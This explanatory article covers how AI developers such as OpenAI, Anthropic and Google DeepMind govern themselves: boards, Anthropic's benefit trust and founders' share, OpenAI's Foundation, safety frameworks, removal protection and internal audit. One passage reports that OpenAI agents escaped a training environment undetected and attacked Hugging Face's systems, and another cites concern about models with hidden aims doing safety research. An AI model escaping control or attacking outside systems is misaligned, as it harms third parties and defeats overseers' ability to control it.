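# Internal oversight and staff dissent at AI developers

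## How AI developers are run and what internal oversight means

Internal oversight at an AI developer means that people or bodies within the company's own structure check management's decisions. These overseers include boards of directors, trusts, committees and safety officers. Staff dissent is employees' open disagreement with a company decision, through any channel. Overseers often learn of a problem only because an employee raises it, and an employee who objects to a decision needs somebody with the power to change it.

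Every large company has some internal oversight, but it draws unusual attention at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors because their leaders describe their own product as possibly catastrophic. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic has warned its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people. Caution also costs money, and Anthropic tells investors that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

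### Who controls a company

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and they approve the largest decisions. The chief executive and the other executives, called management, run the business day to day.

Authority therefore passes from shareholders to directors to management, while information mostly flows the other way. Many directors have full-time jobs elsewhere, meet a few times a year and work from papers that management has prepared. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's stock market filing. In October, its board's safety and risk committee had two members: the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Two people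 in that position can ask good questions but cannot watch the work themselves.

Boards hand detailed work to committees like this one. The most familiar kind is the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY Mellon, chairs OpenAI's audit committee. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* covered his appointment in July 2026. An audit committee usually has help from internal audit, a unit that tests whether the company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. US stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee but have no general rule requiring a safety committee.

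Many technology companies issue one class of stock to the public and another with more votes to founders, so the founders can raise money without losing control. Mark Zuckerberg holds such shares at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out. Anthropic's version is a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The company's seven co-founders hold it through a separate entity in which each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public shareholders have one vote per share and together can cast at most 49.9 percent of the votes. Each founder owns only about 3.2 percent of the ordinary voting stock after the share sale, so without the special share the seven together would cast a little over a fifth of the votes.

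OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This legal form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does not tell them when to do so. A scholar of nonprofit accountability notes in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* that the board decides how to weigh the different interests and what to report about benefits and harms. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, so the affected public cannot.

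The other form is a nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no owners who can collect its profits or vote out its board, and its directors commonly choose their own successors. If it controls a for-profit company, a board with a charitable mission holds the final authority that investors would have in a normal company.

### Where employees stand

Employees have no place in this chain of control, and two features of their contracts affect how freely they can speak. The first is employment at will, the default rule in nearly every American state, which lets an employer dismiss someone, or an employee leave, without stating a cause. Some reasons for dismissal are still illegal, including discrimination and certain kinds of retaliation, meaning punishment for raising a concern. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's large London staff, requires a fair reason for dismissal once an employee has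 served a qualifying period.

The other feature is that AI developers commonly pay staff partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and in restricted stock units, which turn into shares if the employee stays long enough. This pay can be worth far more than a salary. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, has a disclosed holding of about 9.5 million shares, but Rao owned only 153,960 of them outright and held the rest as options, according to a second Financial Express article on the offering. An employee who has yet to receive much of this pay has a reason to avoid dismissal and to want the share price to rise. An employee whose shares are already secure and can be sold may feel less pressure to keep the job, since a rich employee can afford to resign.

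Overseers can also be paid in company shares. Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares through restricted stock units. That is tiny compared with the founders' stakes of roughly 240 million shares each, but it bears on independence, which is how far an overseer can act without depending on the people they oversee for a post, pay or information.

### Three developers

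OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that runs the business. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights, since the Foundation's stake at the restructuring was only 26 percent. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent and employees, former employees and other investors 47 percent. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety across both entities. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of the company, counted 11 Foundation directors in October 2026, nine of whom were also Group directors. The other two were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety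 committee, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose appointment the Foundation announced that September. Both attend the Group's board meetings without a vote.

Below the boards, a committee of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's top management. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety at OpenAI. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

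Anthropic, which its seven co-founders started in 2021, has no nonprofit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special class of stock with no economic value. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The founders' 50.1 percent applies to the election of the remaining directors. Management answers to the board, and the safety and risk committee reports to it. The board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and would have to act through the directors it elects.

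Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to Alphabet's board. Alphabet's two founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes through stock with ten votes a share. No trust or nonprofit has authority over the division. Its published 2025 safety rules assign the review of serious risks to internal councils, including a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). These councils are part of Google's management structure, so their authority comes from the executives whose projects they review.

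### Safety frameworks

A safety framework gives boards and trusts at AI developers a standard to check decisions against. It is the company's published rules on which risks it tests for, what safeguards those risks trigger and who decides. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The core of such a document is a set of if-then rules. The company defines a level of dangerous ability in advance, tests each model for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet legal requirements. Its middle tier for biological and chemical risk begins where a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI commits to withholding the model until it has added more safeguards. Words like "meaningful"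 and "acceptable" leave much to judgment, so it matters who interprets them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The median for risk governance, which covers who decides and who verifies, was 20 percent, but a company that matched its competitors' best commitment on each point would have scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

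The documents have since gained some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, a developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also calls for a framework.

### Why the checks have to work inside

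By the time a model goes on sale and outsiders can test it, its developer may have been using it for months. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it, and they expect the most advanced systems to appear there first. Companies have a commercial reason to use these systems internally, because their own researchers are their scarcest labour and a model that can do part of the researchers' work helps build the next model. The company with the lead also has less and less reason to show its best system to outsiders.

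Stix and colleagues worry most about two dangers. A model with hidden aims could end up doing the company's research, including its safety research, with wide access and looser safeguards than the models customers use. Or a small group could build up great economic and political power without anyone outside the company noticing. Writing in 2025, they relied largely on forecasts and acknowledged that the public knew little about internal use.

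The following year, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a closed training environment undetected and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check that begins at public release comes too late for an event during training. Some of OpenAI's written rules apply before release. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that crosses the highest danger threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", namely for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

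This leaves employees as the first people who can notice risks. After OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They have an obvious stake in saying so, but the claim is hard to dispute for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

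### Four questions for any overseer

Company charts mix up three kinds of work: management, advice and oversight. Management makes decisions and carries them out. Advisers tell management what they think, and management may ignore them. Oversight means reviewing management's decisions on behalf of someone else, with some power to act on the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps these fairly distinct. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and the board-level committee oversees what the leaders did. In other arrangements, the same people do more than one of these jobs. Anthropic says its trust both selects directors and advises the board and leadership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on the Foundation board that oversees the company.

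Since titles are a poor guide, it helps to ask the same four things of every overseer:

- Who can remove it?
- What does it learn without asking management?
- What can it stop?
- Who can appeal to it?

In an invented example, the chief executive of an AI developer creates a Model Risk Committee of three senior engineers and two outside professors. The chief executive picks the members, writes their briefing before each release and can dissolve the committee at will. Under its charter, the committee may block any release.

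Suppose a test now shows that a new model sometimes helps novices get past a difficult step in growing a pathogen. The chief executive's briefing describes the results as broadly in line with earlier models. The committee could veto the release, but it has no access to the test records, so it approves. The engineer who ran the test thinks the briefing is misleading. She could write to a committee member, but under the charter nobody has to read or answer her message, and one of the members is her manager. Otherwise she can only complain to the chief executive, whose briefing she is disputing.

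Suppose she reaches the committee anyway and it votes to block the release. The veto is part of the committee's formal power, which is what the rules let it do. Its effective power is what it can do in practice and make last. Here the block may last only a few days, because the chief executive can dissolve the committee and release the model the next day. Three of the members would also risk their jobs and unvested shares by voting to block.

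Such a committee can still be useful. A chief executive who wants candid advice will get some from it, and abolishing it right after a veto would look bad if it became public. It might also know more than a fully independent panel, because its engineers work on the models every day. But all of this depends on the goodwill of the person it is supposed to check. Giving the committee the raw test results would help with the misleading briefing, and a duty to answer staff would help the engineer. But the chief executive could undo either change as long as he or she had the power to dissolve the committee and rewrite its charter.

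## Who appoints and removes the overseers

A chief executive who can dissolve a safety committee does not have to persuade it. It therefore makes sense to ask who gave the overseers their seats, and who can take the seats back, before asking what they know or what they may forbid. Independence comes down to five arrangements:

- appointment: who chooses the overseer
- removal: who can end the appointment early, and on what grounds
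- term: how long the appointment lasts and who decides on renewal
- pay: who sets it and who can cut it
- financial interest: what the overseer gains or loses when the company's value changes

The power to remove overseers matters most because it affects every decision they make. The power to appoint is used only once, and the person who uses it can misjudge how an appointee will act. In 1974, three US Supreme Court justices appointed by Richard Nixon joined the ruling that forced him to hand over the White House tapes. Nixon could not remove them because federal judges serve for life. An overseer who expects to lose the post after an unwelcome vote may avoid the vote, leaving outsiders no sign of the pressure. Some of the other arrangements work partly as forms of removal. A one-year term ends the appointment unless somebody renews it, and overseers who forfeit shares on departure lose more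 if they are removed.

Management can sometimes control overseers through appointment alone, since it will seldom need to remove anyone if it picks only people who agree with it. Overseers can also lose their posts without being formally removed. Two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 resigned after the board took him back five days later, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounted.

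### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic planned an outside check from its first large funding round. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company had lawyers and academics look for weaknesses in the design, and this work led to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that the public benefit form lets directors weigh the interests of people other than shareholders. But shareholders can still elect, remove and sue directors, who are often paid in shares. Anthropic wanted someone with no stake in its profits to choose some of the directors, so it made the trust a new kind of shareholder, with special stock called Class T.

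*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a five-member board on which the trust would elect one director, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The three lawyers helped design the arrangement as outside counsel, so their account is good evidence of the rules in 2023 but weaker evidence of how well those rules would work.

Anthropic's trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means that its trustees serve a stated aim rather than particular people. That aim, which is also the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust agreement instead gives the right of enforcement to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.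 It does not give that right to the general public, although the trust exists largely for the public's benefit.

### How trustees get and lose their seats

Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures. The trustees have since elected their own successors. Before each election, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, according to Morley and colleagues.

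Each trustee serves a one-year term, and the other trustees decide whether to renew it. The lawyers' stated reason for the short term was to have trustees re-evaluate each other often. If management decided on renewals, the short term would be a serious weakness, because management could drop any trustee who annoyed it within a year. Because the trustees decide instead, the short term poses little risk to them when they are united, though it might let them drop a lone dissenter.

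Only Shah, the chair, remains from 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the other three trustees at the time of the October stock market filing:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
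- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October

The fifth seat was empty.

The turnover has changed the trustees' expertise. Christiano, who resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, is one of the best-known researchers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who reviewed the trust in mid-2026, thought the trustees at that time covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control over AI less so. Bernanke had at least endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction from superhuman AI. Stubbs, who arrived later, brought scientific expertise but not a career in alignment. Thezvi reached a similar verdict from the October filing, calling the trust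 "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This gap in safety expertise matters less if the trustees' main task is to pick good directors than if they are supposed to judge technical risks themselves.

The rules on financial interest are strict for trustees and looser for the directors they elect. The Class T share pays nothing, and the trustees cannot sell it. Reed Hastings, whom the trust put on the board, has a small holding. Financial Express reported that a charitable fund he established told Anthropic it might buy up to $300 million of shares in the offering. Hastings would not profit personally, because the fund's money is committed to charity, but the fund would have more to give away if the share price rose. Christopher Liddell, one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, had a proposed share purchase of $3 million. Shareholdings like these are normal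 for directors, and in 2023 Anthropic named them among the things that pull a board towards shareholders' interests.

### The board majority and the seventh seat

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, to the board, and that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority, ahead of the promised 2027 deadline. It was less clear which directors made up that majority. Kingston first thought Liddell was one of the trust's four directors, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president, instead.

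The trust's majority lasted about five weeks. Jay Kreps, also chosen by the trust, left the board on May 22. By Kingston's count, three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders remained. One of the seven seats was still vacant in late September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which relayed reporting by The Information. The right to elect a majority has little effect while a seat is empty. No outside party had forced the vacancy, and the trust could presumably have filled it sooner.

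The October filing revealed a further limit on the trust's power. The trust freely elects three directors, and shareholders elect three more in a vote decided by the founders' special share. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie. But nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, Head Topics' summary of a CTV News report. Thezvi, who also read the filing, described one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest.

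Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors on the committee that handles nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, as KSL reported. The trust is meant to keep the board independent of management, but its power over the board allowed the company to seat an executive on the committee that can veto the trust's decisive choice.

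The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would need four of the seven directors to vote for it, and they can count on only three votes, because they can replace their own three directors with people who would vote that way. The fourth vote could come from the seventh director, but if that person refuses, the trustees cannot install someone else unless the nominating committee agrees. It could also come from one of the three shareholder-elected directors, but two of those three are the Amodeis.

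The trust also has no say in ordinary business. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, describing the final prospectus, notes that the trust appoints and advises while the directors decide on strategy. Anthropic planned it this way from the start, writing in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on long-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders had reason to test new models for catastrophic risks rather than rush to be first to market.

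### The founders' share

The first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no special share for the founders. A deal lawyer who compared the seven drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that a later version added one. Until then, the trust's Class T stock was the only special source of control. In September 2026, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, which Business Standard likened to the founders' arrangement at the software company Palantir.

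Founder LLC holds the founders' share, called Class F. Its seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos pointed out that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

The share carries 50.1 percent of the general votes no matter how many other shares exist. Holders of Class A, the stock that the public can buy, therefore cannot outvote it even if they all vote the same way, and issuing more stock only divides their 49.9 percent among more shares. The seven founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6 percent of the total vote after the offering, or 11.2 percent combined. When the founders act together, they control 61.3 percent of the vote, leaving 38.7 percent for everyone else.

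A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how the Class F share votes, so four of the seven founders can direct the whole 50.1 percent, and the three who disagree cannot vote their portion separately. Some decisions need a higher threshold, according to Libnanews. If the members cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Dario Amodei needs three allies to control the outcome. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which concentrated power in one person when it went public.

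Class F has no expiry date, but if the LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. If exactly three founders were left, this process would not start, and two of them could direct the share by ordinary majority vote. Lichtenberg calculated that each founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still keep a say in the Class F vote, so they could fulfill their pledge to donate 80 percent without losing that say.

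Once Class F is gone, the trust keeps its appointment rights and Class A holders fill the remaining seats. Class T does not expire, so the trust's position improves over time unless someone changes the rules first.

### Whether shareholders can overrule the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, questioned how much power investors had over the trust. Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but had not disclosed how large that supermajority had to be.

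The company included this "failsafe" because it regarded the trust as an experiment and thought such a design was rarely right at the first attempt. The required supermajority would grow as the trust's power grew, since there would be more experience to rely on and more at stake. According to the lawyers' account, the trustees could also agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

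Later disclosures addressed part of the criticism. In 2024 the obvious threat was a bloc of large investors, above all Amazon and Google. Most holders of Class N stock are now strategic partners, including those two companies, and the stock has no vote except where the law requires one. Investors who buy Class A shares cannot outvote the founders on general matters either. But the same disclosures shifted the concern from the investors to the founders, who had chosen the trust's design.

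The founders' power depends on the voting threshold and on which shares count. Reports have put the threshold at 85 percent, but neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor its lawyers' account includes that figure. The table uses an assumed threshold of 85 percent of all votes that could be cast, and compares a vote that includes the Class F share with one limited to Class A holders.

| | Class F and Class A vote | Only Class A votes |
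|---|---|---|
| Votes of the seven founders together | 61.3% | about 22.4% |
| Votes of all other holders | 38.7% | about 77.6% |
| Portion of the other holders' votes needed to reach 85% | about 61% | about 81% |
| Fewest founders who can block a change | four | five |

Whether or not Class F counts, the founders can block changes to the trust even if everyone else supports them, since blocking takes only a little more than 15 percent of the vote, but they cannot abolish the trust alone. Counting Class F makes it easier for them to remove the trust's powers, because they need three-fifths of the other votes instead of four-fifths.

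Thezvi reads the filing as allowing a different route, in which the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This suggests that Class E, the special stock Anthropic is giving its staff, counts in such a vote. Business Standard had described that stock in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If thezvi is right, outside shareholders may not matter much in a dispute over the trust's survival, and the founders would have to persuade their own employees.

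The founders' share arguably makes the trust safer. Before it existed, shareholders with no commitment to the mission could in principle have assembled the supermajority. Now they need the founders, who have given up much of their financial motive. But the trust exists to check the company's leaders, and some of those leaders would help decide its future. The trustees are therefore well protected against investors who want more profit, but much less so against founders who sincerely believe the trustees are wrong.

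If somebody without a duty to the mission gets hold of the Class T share, there is one fallback. According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow provisions on its public benefit purpose. As at any public benefit corporation, though, the directors themselves would decide what those provisions required.

### OpenAI's Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has the power to appoint and replace the directors of OpenAI Group. Investors do not elect a separate bloc of directors, and no committee of the Group can veto the Foundation's choice. On paper, this is a stronger power than the one Anthropic's trust has.

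Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board. A simple majority is six, so the two who serve only on the Foundation's board would need at least four of the other nine to remove anyone. Those nine would be voting on colleagues with whom they had made the disputed decisions, and perhaps on themselves. Altman, whom the Group's board is supposed to supervise, is one of the nine. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, so they can replace a director without judging their own conduct.

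The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. But state attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, which gave Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, leverage over its restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, subject to several conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company and obtained its promise to stay in the state.

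Under Delaware's terms, the Foundation keeps its power over the Group's board. On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, must stay with the Foundation. Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the Group's. Within a year, the Foundation was to have at least two directors, including that chair, who did not serve on the Group's board.

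Zico Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. It was less independent when OpenAI created it in May 2024, because its members were four directors, including Altman, and five members of staff. Altman left that September, and Kolter became chair. He served with Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former top lawyer at Sony. Only Kolter and Christiano sit on the Foundation's board but not the Group's, so any other Foundation director on the committee also helps govern the business whose safety it reviews.

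Christiano's appointment in September 2026 gave the Foundation its second separate director about a month before the one-year deadline. He had led alignment work at OpenAI and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees, so he brought technical knowledge that most of the board lacks. His appointment also showed that a condition set by a regulator could change who sat on the board.

Two votes out of 11 are a small minority. The Delaware terms keep the committee's chair, Kolter, off the Group's board, but the Foundation's other directors could replace him with a more agreeable outsider and still meet that condition. The attorneys general could object if the directors were neglecting the charity's mission, but they would first have to learn of the problem and then be willing to sue.

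### Protecting overseers from removal

Governments have long had to protect officials from the people those officials might inconvenience, and one of their solutions could work in companies. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, it gave the commissioners fixed, staggered terms and allowed the president to remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, over policy disagreements. After Humphrey died, his estate sued for his unpaid salary, and in 1935 the Supreme Court held that Roosevelt had needed one of the listed reasons.

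An AI developer could give similar protection to the members of a safety committee. Each member would serve a fixed term of several years, with pay set in advance. Members could be removed during their term only for serious misconduct, neglect or an undisclosed conflict of interest, and not for disagreeing about a release. Somebody other than management, perhaps a trust or a retired judge, would decide whether there were grounds for removal and publish the reasons.

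The rule needs other rules to support it, because management could get rid of an overseer without dismissing anyone. It could abolish the committee, move its powers to a new one, leave seats empty or wait for terms to expire. The company would therefore have to put the committee in its charter, require an outsider's consent to any change and set a deadline for filling vacancies. An employee on the committee would also need protection in their ordinary job, because a senior engineer whose seat is safe could still lose their salary and unvested shares.

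Delaware law limits how far a company can protect its directors from removal. By default, shareholders may remove a director with or without cause. If the board is staggered, meaning that only some directors come up for election each year, the default is that shareholders need cause. In 2015 a Delaware court struck down a for-cause rule at a company that no longer had a staggered board. Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups with three-year terms once the founders' share has ended, so some of its directors may then gain this protection. The charter would determine whether the trust could still remove the directors it chose without cause. Trustees and outside committee members are easier to protect, because a trust agreement or a contract can set their terms.

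The main objection is that protected overseers answer to nobody. The Supreme Court took a similar view of government in 2020, when it struck down removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed in his opinion that the director wielded great power without answering to voters or to anyone they had elected. The constitutional rule does not apply to private companies, but protected overseers there would also hold power without accountability. A safety committee might be incompetent, come to serve an outside cause, or be so afraid of blame that it blocked useful medical systems for years. Shareholders would bear the losses and have no remedy, and the committee's members would have no better claim to speak for the public than the executives they overruled.

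Anthropic built its failsafe in response to this objection. Morley and colleagues describe the supermajority vote as a safeguard for shareholders against the trustees' actions. But whoever can assemble the supermajority can also use it against trustees who are doing their job well. Under a rule against removal without cause, bad overseers still leave when their terms end, or sooner if an impartial judge finds misconduct. The rule is meant to make the company accept decisions it dislikes in the meantime.

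Protection from removal also makes the first appointments more important. If management appoints friends to a committee and makes them hard to remove, even a later board that wants tougher people will struggle to replace them. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and OpenAI's directors choose one another. For removal protection to produce independence, a company would have to let people outside its leadership choose some of the first overseers, and neither company has done so.

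## What the overseers are told

When part-time directors work from management's papers, the executives they review hold most of the facts. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that those executives may pass on the news that directors would like to hear. OpenAI's directors said they dismissed Altman in 2023 for a lack of candour.

A manager can mislead a board without lying. Whoever condenses thousands of test results into a few pages decides which doubts to include. Schuett adds that the people who test a model during development are often the people who built it, and they may play down a worrying result without noticing. The result then passes from researcher to team lead to executive, and each can soften it a little.

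Facts can reach an overseer by four routes, and somebody can filter each of them:

- management briefings: executives choose the subjects, the wording and the timing
- direct contact with staff: managers can influence who speaks to a director, and employees who fear for their jobs may hold back
- internal audit: the auditors report to the board, but executives can withhold records or put informal pressure on them
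- outside assessors: the company decides what they may examine and often what they may publish

### Briefings and conversations

When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it promised the trustees notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy added notice of model launches. After the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided to go ahead with a model, they were to share the decision, the report on the model's capabilities and any feedback with the board and the trust before proceeding. The trustees would therefore get advance notice of an important launch from the same two people who had approved it. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and it produced broader risk reports in February and August 2026.

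OpenAI's leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on safety tests for major releases. In September 2024 OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release, though it did not say how often. The *Preparedness Framework* lets the committee require further reports from the leadership. Under the memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee's chair, Kolter, also receives the safety information that the Group's directors get.

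All of this material comes from management. As far as their public documents show, neither company promises its overseers private conversations with researchers. Delaware law lets a director inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to the job. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so they would have to rely on the narrower inspection right that shareholders have, or ask the directors they elected to look. But a right to inspect helps only overseers who know which records to ask for, and a researcher can tell them about a test that was left out of the briefing.

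The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet the company's auditors separately from management. A safety committee could usefully hold the same kind of session with the people who test models for dangerous abilities. The committee would learn less if executives chose who attended.

### Internal audit

Companies in other industries give the board its own staff, an internal audit unit. Schuett explains the unit's role with a scheme that is especially popular in finance. The teams that make the product are responsible for its risks. Specialists, such as a security or compliance team, help and challenge those teams. The auditors take no part in this work and check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. When a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, the head of audit can tell it how far to trust that estimate.

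An internal audit starts with a charter from the board that defines what the auditors may examine and entitles them to the records and people they need. The board, not the chief executive, should also appoint the head of audit and approve the unit's budget, since executives could otherwise punish an unwelcome finding. The head of audit then ranks the company's risks and proposes a plan for the coming months, which the board approves. For each item on the plan, auditors read documents, interview staff, sit in on meetings and test whether a control works as described. They report what they found, and management agrees to fix the problems by a certain date. The auditors later check the fixes and tell the board if any are late or if management has decided to accept the risk.

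In the hypothetical pathogen test, an auditor would have compared the chief executive's briefing with the test records and asked the engineer how she interpreted them. The board would have learned about the mismatch without the engineer having to accuse anyone.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works through the practical choices, starting with what to audit. Auditors can examine the model, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves. They can examine the systems around it, such as access controls, activity logs and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Or they can examine governance, including release approvals, escalation and the power to override a safeguard.

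Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper, cause less delay and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. A company that audited its models once a year could therefore release three models between audits, while its approval rules might hardly change.

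It is harder to decide how much access auditors should have. Sharing an organisation chart carries little risk, but auditors who see code, logs and unreleased models could leak them. Gomez and colleagues suggest different levels of access for different auditors, secure rooms for the most sensitive material and limits on how long access lasts. They see advantages in a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists, because employees can handle secrets that the company will not show to a contractor.

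Executives have some reason to resist internal audits. Schuett accepts that auditors could annoy researchers and delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit might have added weeks or months if the auditors had found flaws in the tests. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, so a company would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing. Senior managers can also informally undermine the audit unit's independence, especially if the auditors hope to get another job in the company later.

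An audit may leave directors worse informed if they treat a clean report as proof of safety. The auditors might confirm that a team ran every test on its list when the list had no test for the ability that mattered. Schuett recalls an old worry about accounting, that an audit can lend a company legitimacy even if the audit lacks substance. Research in other industries associates internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but fraud has a long record to learn from. Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit unit, so nobody had tested the idea there.

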